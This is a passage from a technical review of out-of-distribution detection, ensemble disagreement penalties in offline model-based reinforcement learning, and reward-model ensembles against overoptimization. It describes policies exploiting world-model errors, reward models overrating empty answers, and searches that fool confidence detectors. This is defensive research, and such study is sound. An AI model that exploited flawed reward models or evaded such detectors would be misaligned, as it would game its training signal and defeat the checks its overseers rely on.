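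Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to estimate how much error any feature-based detector would share. They used four networks trained on ImageNet to extract features from ImageNet images and from three OOD datasets. One dataset contains textures, another contains plants and animals, and the third, ImageNet-OOD, contains photographs of categories that ImageNet lacks. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish ImageNet features from OOD features and tested it on held-out examples. A real detector has no examples of the OOD data to train on, but even with them the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder datasets. Li and colleagues attribute its remaining error to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible. That is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better, but the oracle's performance is a reasonable estimate of the best a feature-based detector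 could achieve.

Mahalanobis distance fell well short of the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. Suppose the features have 1,000 independent directions, each with variance 1, and OOD images differ from ordinary ones only by a shift of 5 standard deviations along one of them. A detector using only that direction would have an AUROC above 0.999. But the squared Mahalanobis distance sums contributions from all 1,000 directions. For ordinary images it averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the shift adds only 25 to that average, so the AUROC drops to about 0.65.

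Li and colleagues measured this effect by letting the detector use only the 32 to 256 principal components (the directions of greatest variation) that worked best for a given OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and it nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers among the four networks. But choosing the components required OOD examples, and the components that helped with ImageNet-OOD hurt detection on the other two datasets.

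Modeling the training features more accurately doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues gradually replaced a Gaussian's fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The Gaussian fit the training data steadily worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved throughout.

Confidence-based scores can both flag ordinary inputs as novel and miss novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the right label is unclear even though the image is ordinary. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only around 0.6. Networks were also as confident about striped textures as about ordinary images. Every confidence score they tried had an average recall below 40% across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images.

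They found the same problem in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, mostly on varied genres such as fiction and conversation, was 96% accurate on that data. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar inputs, only about 5% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions were flagged, no better than flagging at random. The task was the same for the captions, so whether this failure matters depends on how often the model misjudged them.

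Indistinguishable features would be especially harmful in a reward model, because they would cause both a scoring error and the detector's failure to catch it. If the model's features don't distinguish a warranted apology from an empty one, it will give both the same score, and a detector that uses those features will miss the empty one.

### Ensembles, outliers and larger models

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Combining features and logits helped on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. They object that the epistemic uncertainty ensembles estimate is still about which known label applies, and that it shrinks as ordinary data accumulate. It would vanish with unlimited ordinary data, even though OOD inputs would still exist.

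To illustrate this, they trained a final layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the whole distribution of weights that fit the data. As they added training data, that distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model. The argument is convincing for a final layer whose weights the data determine, but less so for an ensemble of whole networks. Flexible networks can agree on every ordinary input and still differ on others, so more data of the same kind may not remove their disagreement.

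Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training set and trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on them. Liu and colleagues used a related method that trains the network to give outliers high energy, and average recall on their six datasets rose from 67% to 97%, with the false positive rate held at 5%. Li and colleagues also found better detection on most datasets of new categories, but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike natural photographs. However, accuracy fell on ordinary images, and it fell by more than 10% on images with covariate shift. A reward model trained this way might become worse at judging the new and better answers that RLHF is meant to produce.

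Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often didn't put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Detection improves slowly as models get larger. On ImageNet-OOD, at a 5% false positive rate, the softmax detector's recall was 17% with a small network and 44% with the largest one tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Indistinguishable features still caused more than 5% error in that model, and the best practical detector still performed well below the oracle.

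### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of networks can be highly confident on inputs extremely far from anything in the training set, where one might expect confidence to fall. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each.

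If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the maximum softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if the gap in a two-class network grows by 0.5 per unit of α, increasing α by 20 adds 10 to the gap, enough to move the network from even odds to a probability of 0.99995. The theorem covers almost every direction, and dividing the logits by a temperature only delays the effect.

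Mahalanobis distance avoids this particular failure. Logits are linear in the features, so they can grow without limit only if the features do, and then the distance also grows.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, and then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images.

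They also ran an optimizer against the confidence score. Starting from smoothed random noise, it changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale to maximize the classifier's confidence. The table gives AUROCs for the softmax detector on three versions of the classifier: one with ordinary training, one also trained to give low confidence on noise, and one trained to do so on noise that a search had altered to raise confidence.

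| Images to detect | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered by search | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs altered to fool the classifier | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |

With ordinary training, the detector was decent at detecting noise but almost always wrong on noise altered by the search. Training on unaltered noise gave a perfect score on such noise but no protection against the search. Training on noise altered by 40 optimization steps protected against the same kind of search, even when the test used 200 steps, and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. But even with this training, the AUROC was close to chance when the search started from real photographs instead of noise.

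Confidence scores can mislead when applied to a reward model. A reward model has a single output r, so its softmax probability is always 1 and its energy is −r. An alarm for high energy would flag the answers with the lowest rewards and rate the most overrated ones as the most familiar. The model's confidence that answer A is better than answer B, σ(r(A) − r(B)), has the same problem because it is close to 1 whenever the model badly overrates A. Feature distances are easier to apply to reward models, and researchers have used Mahalanobis distance on both reward-hacked answers and whole conversations.

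### When detection can be learned at all

The failures described so far involve particular scores, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from ordinary data alone. In their framework, a "domain" pairs an ordinary distribution with an OOD one, and the algorithm gets n examples, all from the ordinary distribution. Detection is learnable over a set of domains if, as n grows, a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its class of detectors allows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set.

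When ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs overlap, generally no algorithm can learn from the training data to make the best choice in every case. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs between 1 and 3. An input of 1.5 could be either, and it is best to accept it if OOD inputs are rare but reject it if they are common. The training data contain no information about how common OOD inputs are, so the algorithm can't tell which policy is better.

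Detection can fail even without overlap, because the OOD distribution might sit in a gap between training examples, and an algorithm trained without OOD data has no way to determine which gaps are safe. Fang and colleagues proved that for fully connected networks, and for softmax and energy detectors built on them, detection is learnable over all non-overlapping domains only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the guarantee has little practical value. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC.

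These are worst-case results, and modest assumptions change them. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that the impossibility result for non-overlapping domains holds even if the algorithm may use any detector and as much data as each domain requires. But they proved that detection becomes learnable if some minimum distance separates OOD inputs from ordinary ones. With enough ordinary examples to cover the region they come from, a detector can flag any input farther than that distance from all of them. Detection is also learnable for non-overlapping domains if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

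An optimized language model's answers aren't separated from the starting model's in that way. Under the reweighting formula of Higuchi and colleagues, the optimized model gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could produce, and to no others. Since both models can produce the same answers, even the best possible detector would sometimes be wrong about which model an answer came from.

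### Detecting errors instead of novelty

A detector may not need to know which distribution an input came from, as long as it catches the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues argue for this goal, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. The goal requires no boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but it depends on the particular model, since another network would make different mistakes.

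To measure the difference between detecting novelty and detecting errors, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every image from the OOD datasets and no others, and checked how many of the classifier's errors it caught. Even on datasets of new categories, it missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. With covariate shift and adversarial attacks it missed more, and it also rejected many correct predictions. The ranking of six real detectors also changed when the team scored them on errors instead of novelty.

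The same detectors can serve either goal, but the change of goal suggests one way to fit them better. Even a good classifier gets some of its training images wrong, and a detector fitted to all the training data learns to treat those images as safe. When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified images, the average recall of one simple detector rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

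Other researchers have adopted the idea. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses it to study how to set alarm thresholds, partly because it avoids the ambiguity about what counts as OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to vision systems for landing aircraft. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) changes the definition so that an image is in scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features its output relies on. This could catch a confident prediction made when those features are absent. It might not catch the apology case, where the feature the reward model relied on was present but the model should not have relied on it.

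Trying to detect errors rather than novelty also answers part of the criticism from Li and colleagues. An ordinary photograph with an unclear label is a false alarm for a novelty detector, but the model may well misclassify it, so an alarm may be useful. Consistent with this, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at catching misclassified images, in a comparison covering four image datasets and two kinds of network.

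The best detector for OOD images depended on the type of network and on how much the images differed from the training data. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the OOD images resembled the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew more different. Other methods did best with fine-tuned vision transformers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a study of 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks, in which no detector was best for every training method.

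Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that measurements of a trained network can help a developer choose a detector without knowing what shift to expect. They measured how tightly the features of each class cluster and how evenly the classes are spread, then trained a simple model to predict a shortlist of good detectors from these measurements. They fitted the model on one network design and applied it to another, without any OOD data for the new networks. The performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. They also found that discarding minor feature directions, using only training data, broadly improved detection in convolutional networks, so developers can remove some irrelevant features without knowing the shift. But all the shifts in this comparison came from existing image datasets,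 and a detector that ranks well on those could still fail against a search like the one Hein and colleagues ran.

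## Penalizing ensemble disagreement in learned models of the environment

Most of the detectors described so far rely on one network's density estimates, features or confidence, whereas ensembles rely on disagreement among several networks. World models are a demanding test of this idea, because a policy trained inside one scores higher by finding places where the model is too optimistic.

### Training a policy on logged data

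Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error, which can be expensive or dangerous in settings such as driving and medicine. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses only a log of past behavior. Each record (s, a, r, s′) gives a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state.

Model-based methods first fit a world model to the log, typically one that predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state. Starting from a logged state, the policy picks an action, receives a predicted next state from the model, and repeats this for k steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the policy on these simulated rollouts. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) points out that the agent can't explore, so it can't collect data to correct the model's errors.

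*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) tried this without any safeguard on four simulated robots. The policies improved at first and often matched the best methods that used no world model. But on three of the robots, performance in the real simulator could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, which suggested that the policies were over-exploiting the model. A developer with only a log would have no real scores to show when to stop training.

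The standard way to estimate where such a model is unreliable is a deep ensemble, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced for this purpose. Each neural network in the ensemble predicts a distribution, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the variance of the combined prediction is

average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first term estimates the randomness of the environment, and the second measures disagreement, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For example, if two networks predict that a robot will move 1.0 and 1.4 meters, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the combined variance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, most of it from disagreement.

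### Lowering the reward or ending the rollout

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for a state and action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The argument for this formula concerns a policy's return, which is the sum of its rewards with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. Each wrong prediction puts the policy in a different next state from the one it would have reached in reality. Let G(s, a) be the average real value of the predicted next state minus that of the true next state. Yu and colleagues show that the errors add up exactly:

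return in the model − real return = γ · E[Σ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the average is over imagined rollouts. If λ · u is at least γ · |G| for every state and action, it follows that

real return ≥ return in the model with penalized rewards

The penalized score is then a lower bound on a policy's real return, so training maximizes that bound instead of an estimate that could be far too high. Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy falls short of any other policy by at most 2λ times the total uncertainty along that other policy's imagined rollouts. It should therefore do about as well as the policy that produced the log, since the model should be accurate along that policy's rollouts.

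These guarantees require a u that never underestimates the error. Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, and they concede that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It isn't strictly a measure of disagreement, because it is small when the networks make different predictions that each have a low standard deviation. Yu and colleagues also tuned λ instead of using its theoretical value, which can be very large. If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, that value is 99, so an error estimate of 0.01 would cancel nearly all of the maximum reward for a step.

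MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, uses a hard limit. It computes the largest difference between any two networks' predictions of the next state. If this exceeds a threshold, the model moves the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a fixed penalty at every step. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this pessimistic model can't exceed its real return by much, provided the model is accurate for every state and action where the difference is within the threshold. However, the model underestimates the return of good policies that go beyond the threshold, and the earlier they do so, the larger the underestimate.

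Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the softer penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an approach similar to MOReL's, but ends the rollout with zero reward from then on instead of imposing a large penalty. This deters the policy only if the expected reward from continuing would have been positive.

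Penalties usually improve results. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with a similar method without the penalty on 12 combinations of simulated robot and logged data, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for the other method, and scored higher on 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was large. On data that included expert behavior, a one-legged robot called Hopper scored 56.0 without the penalty and 23.7 with it. In another test, the log contained runs of a four-legged robot going straight ahead, and the new task rewarded running at a 30-degree angle. The average return was 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it, compared with 2,312 for the best run in the log.

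### An example with three routes

In a made-up example of how a penalty changes a decision, a robot tries to get as far as it can in ten seconds. Three world models predict its progress in meters along each of three routes. For each route, the penalty u is the largest difference between any two models' predictions, and λ is 0.5.

| Route | Predictions | Average | Largest difference | Penalized score | Actual progress |
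|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the shelves | 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Through a narrow gap | 10.0, 9.0, 2.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Through a glass door | 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 1.0 |

Suppose first that the robot can only go around the shelves or through the gap. Without a penalty, the planner picks the gap, because two of the models wrongly predict that the robot will fit. With any λ above about 0.13, it picks the route around the shelves. A HALT rule with a threshold of 1 meter has the same effect.

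Another possible route goes through the glass door, which is closed. The door was open in every logged run, and the camera images look the same either way. All three models therefore wrongly predict that the way is clear, and this route gets the highest penalized score. No value of λ fixes this, because the models disagree equally little about this route and the safe one. A HALT threshold low enough to exclude the route through the door would exclude the safe route too.

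A disagreement penalty can't detect a shared error like this one, and neither can more recent ensemble methods. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) average over the models that predict the lowest values, giving the most pessimistic ones the most weight. They prove that this keeps the estimated return below the real one, up to a correction term, if the ensemble contains the true dynamics. They consider this condition easy to meet with good data and many models, but extra models wouldn't help with the glass door because they would all learn from the same log.

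Lin and colleagues' bound is also very sensitive to this condition. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the chance that the true dynamics are missing from the ensemble by their distance from it and by nearly two million times the largest reward. No policy's return can exceed 100 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if that chance or distance is tiny.

### Replaying policies that exploited their model

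Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested whether an ensemble detects the particular errors that a policy exploits, which better scores don't show. They trained policies inside a world model for 500 iterations with no penalty. They compared the return the model predicted for each policy with the policy's return in the real simulator, and kept the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most.

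Next, they ran these five policies inside the model and recorded the ensemble's uncertainty at every step. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the real simulator, ran it for one step, and compared the true next state with the predicted one. This gave the true error of each prediction the policies had relied on, even in states the robot might never have reached in reality.

For comparison, they tested the same uncertainty scores on logs from policies other than the one that produced the training data, a shift that didn't come from optimizing against the model. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the true error, where 1 means the score ranks the errors perfectly and 0 means it is useless. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot.

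| Uncertainty score | HalfCheetah, other policies' logs | HalfCheetah, exploitative rollouts | Hopper, other policies' logs | Hopper, exploitative rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
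| KL divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The three good scores were clearly worse at ranking the errors that optimization had found in HalfCheetah, but about as good as before in Hopper. Two robots are too few to show which result is typical, but the HalfCheetah result shows that a detector can do worse on optimizer-induced shift than its performance on ordinary shift suggests. Lu and colleagues conclude that the field needs penalties that better detect the errors arising in this kind of training.

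MOPO subtracts the score itself from the reward, so the size of the score matters as well as the ranking. On exploitative rollouts, the linear correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and the true error was only 0.52 in HalfCheetah and 0.55 in Hopper.

The experiment may also be too easy because the five policies trained without a penalty, so nothing had steered them toward errors on which the models agree. A policy that trains with the penalty is rewarded for finding those errors, and the correlation on its rollouts could be lower, but Lu and colleagues didn't measure this.

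### Tracking error more than distance

Lu and colleagues found that errors in a rollout tend to come in sudden spikes, after which the predictions may become accurate again. They therefore also tested the scores as alarms on the exploitative rollouts. The ensemble standard deviation detected the worst 10% of prediction errors with an AUROC of 0.90 and the worst 1% with an AUROC of 0.93. It was worse at detecting the states and actions farthest from anything in the log, with AUROCs of 0.79 for the farthest 10% and 0.90 for the farthest 1%. Despite the high AUROC for the worst 1% of prediction errors, the share of alarms that were correct averaged only about 25% across levels of recall.

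Disagreement therefore detects model error better than it detects novelty, which may be an advantage. A world model can be accurate far from its data, for example because the same physics applies there, and a policy may need to go there to improve. In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, the logged data came from HalfCheetah running, and the new task also rewarded jumping. The best logged run had a return of 1,809, and MOPO reached 4,017 by visiting states that weren't in the log. A penalty on distance from the data would have discouraged this. Guérin and colleagues similarly argued for detecting a classifier's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs.

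However, an ensemble's members can also agree on inputs far from the training data without good reason, so their agreement doesn't show that the prediction is right. Lu and colleagues connect their finding to feature collapse, in which a network gives nearly the same internal features to inputs that are far apart.

Performance also depended heavily on settings. When Lu and colleagues tuned the type of penalty, its weight, the number of models and the length of rollouts for each of 12 tasks, the average score rose from 34 to 65. The best weights ranged from 0.2 to 39. A developer who has only logged data can't find such settings by trying out policies in the real environment. Lu and colleagues also tested a more realistic approach, a fixed recipe that adjusted the weight automatically, and it averaged 49.

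Results also depend on what the log contains. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) added a disagreement penalty to a world model that works from camera images. The resulting method scored 62 on varied data from a running robot, compared with 25 for simple imitation of the log. On expert data it scored only 11, compared with 67 for imitation. Expert logs contain few mistakes, so the model may have had little chance to learn their consequences, and the penalty did not make up for that.

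### Failures with a perfect model

If penalties work by protecting a policy from model errors, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned world model with the real simulator and changing nothing else. The table shows scores for MOBILE, a leading penalty method, and RAVL, their proposed alternative. "Mixed" data come from all of a policy's training up to a medium level of skill.

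| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |

A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero, and the policy collapses on most tasks. Any other penalty method that follows this training procedure would fail in the same way, since its penalty would also be zero.

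Short rollouts cause the problem. These methods learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s, through the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Suppose an agent moves along a line by at most 1 meter per step, the logged positions lie between 0 and 2 meters, and each imagined rollout starts at a logged position and lasts three steps. The agent can get past 4 meters only on the last step. The position 4.5 can therefore appear as a next state s′, whose value the update uses, but never as a starting state s, whose value the update corrects. If Q overestimates the value there, no update corrects it. The policy learns to head for 4.5 meters, and the overestimate spreads to the states that lead there. Sims and colleagues call states that rollouts can reach only on their last step "edge-of-reach".

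In a simple two-dimensional world with perfect dynamics, Sims and colleagues corrected the values of only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of all states, and this solved the problem completely. On the standard tasks, they found that predicted rewards would have had to be around 10⁸ to explain the exploding value estimates, but the predictions stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards.

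"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" concludes that the existing penalties help mostly by accident, because disagreement among world models tends to rise away from the logged data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. The paper's method, RAVL, instead trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state, which lowers the value of states where they disagree. The ensemble still serves as a novelty detector, but it detects states unfamiliar to the value function rather than to the world model.

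Sims and colleagues make a strong case that benchmark scores can't show how well a disagreement penalty protects against errors in a world model. Their result might also help explain why Lu and colleagues often got better scores with longer rollouts, which leave fewer states at the edge of what the rollouts can reach. But the result doesn't show that model errors are harmless. Lu and colleagues measured them directly, and Sims and colleagues note that the learned models on these benchmarks are highly accurate. Developers with less accurate models may need both kinds of pessimism.

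### Doing without uncertainty estimates

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, question whether uncertainty estimates are good enough to use, reporting that those from deep networks were inaccurate in some offline tasks and led to poor policies. Their method omits the uncertainty estimate u. It trains the value function on both logged and imagined data, with an added term that lowers values for imagined states and actions and raises them for logged ones. A policy that leaves the data gets a high value only if the predicted rewards are large enough to outweigh this term.

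COMBO doesn't rely on a detector that can miss errors, but it has no estimate of where the model is right, so it may also undervalue good new behavior. Lu and colleagues were unsure whether COMBO's early advantage over penalty methods came from those methods' bad uncertainty estimates, implementation details or a limit of the penalty approach. After tuning, their penalty method averaged 65.2 on the 12 tasks, compared with 64.1 for COMBO. This suggests that an ensemble can match COMBO if the developer can find good settings.

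### Every imperfect model misranks some policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how accurate a world model must be to rule out exploitation altogether. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in reality. For instance, policy A might have a return of 10 in reality and 9 in the model, while policy B has 8 in reality and 11 in the model. An optimizer that relies on the model would replace A with B.

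By the main theorem, this is almost unavoidable. For any reasonably rich set of policies, an imperfect model misranks at least one pair unless the model and reality rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a small change raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form a misranked pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two returns rise and fall together, so the rankings are identical. The result holds even if the set contains only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

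The theorem doesn't say that the misranking is large or that an optimizer will find it, and it assumes finitely many states and actions. The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a pair only if the model and reality each prefer a different policy by more than ε. Let δ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the effective planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

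H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1, the reward for one perfect step, an error of δ = 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 raises the horizon to 101, so a model must be about 100 times as accurate to plan roughly ten times as far ahead. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, including in states far from the data, it could be close to 1, and the safe horizon would then be only about two steps.

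These results strengthen the case for detecting unreliable regions, because a policy that avoids them depends only on the model's error elsewhere. Pessimism doesn't remove misranking, though, because a model with penalties or a HALT state is still imperfect and the same proof applies to it. When their assumptions hold, the lower bounds of MOPO and MOReL prevent the model from greatly overrating a bad policy. The model may still cause a good policy to be rejected, but that is a safer mistake.

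### When to trust a prediction

A model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether a particular decision based on it is sound. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, stresses that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. It also proves that a model can be completely wrong about the next state and still give every policy exactly the right value, if the error concerns something irrelevant to the reward.

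Zhu and colleagues also prove that observing an agent's failures may not reveal their cause. The agent might do badly because its world model was wrong or because its planner made poor use of a good model. They construct environments in which these two cases produce identical records however long the agent runs, because the difference would show only if the agent tried actions that it never takes.

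Their rule compares two behaviors, an existing one and a change that the world model recommends. The agent accepts the change only if

predicted gain > bound on model error + bound on estimation error

Otherwise, if the predicted gain looks promising, the agent collects data to check the model. The required gain can be large, as a simple version of the error bound shows. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the predicted next-state distribution is off by at most 0.01 in total variation. With 10 steps remaining, the predicted gain from a change of action must exceed 0.9. With 100 steps remaining, it must exceed 99, almost the highest return possible.

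Developers can get tighter bounds by comparing predicted gains with real gains on a calibration set of past decisions. This limits how often the agent accepts a harmful change, but only if new decisions resemble those in the calibration set. They may not if a planner searches for large predicted gains. Zhu and colleagues give a second guarantee that holds however the agent chooses its proposals, but it requires samples of every action in every state, which is feasible only in small environments.

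The tests used three benchmarks in which language models choose software tools and fill in their parameters. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the average success rate was 63% without a world model and 51% when the agent always followed one. A pessimistic baseline reached 76% and Dual-Frontier 92%, but Dual-Frontier relies on checking the world model, which a method limited to old logs can't do. On one of the three benchmarks, the pessimistic baseline succeeded on 42% of tasks, compared with 69% for the agent without a world model.

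## Penalizing ensemble disagreement in learned reward models

Developers can apply disagreement penalties to reward models in the same way as to world models. They train several reward models on the same human comparisons, score each answer with all of them, and lower the reward where the scores differ. Unlike in the robot experiments, they usually start from a pretrained language model instead of training from scratch, and they often use the same one for every member of the ensemble.

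### Combining the scores

Training a policy on an ensemble of reward models requires combining their scores into a single reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for doing this. If five models give an answer the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, the mean is 3 and the worst case, or lowest score, is −1. The third rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean. The variance here is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the reward is 1.

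The mean gives the least protection. If four members score a poor answer 0 and the fifth scores it 20, the mean is 4. The worst-case rule overrates an answer only if every member does, but one member's overly low score is enough to reject a good answer. The variance penalty is a compromise, and it requires choosing λ.

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who can replace p with a more pessimistic distribution at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

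−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where the average is over p. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If p is Gaussian, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For the five scores above, the exact formula and the Gaussian version compare as follows.

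| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −5.00 |

At β = 0.25, the variance penalty pushes the reward far below the lowest score that any member gave, and no reweighting of the five scores could give an average that low. Five scores also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71% if the scores are Gaussian. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, and their formula is reliable only if the distribution it starts from is accurate. For example, if all five members score an answer 4, the formula returns 4 for every β, even if that score is wrong.

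Human comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, which complicates the worst-case rule further. A reward model that adds 10 to all its scores for one prompt fits the comparisons equally well. The mean still ranks the answers in the same order, but the minimum may come from whichever model has the lowest offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

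### Tests against a gold reward model

To tell whether optimization has gone too far, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. Coste and colleagues used a design by Leo Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model compared pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller "proxy" reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized a language model against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

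Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and in the order of the training data.

In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. More search never lowered the gold score under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, and lowered it under the mean only when the labels were noisy.

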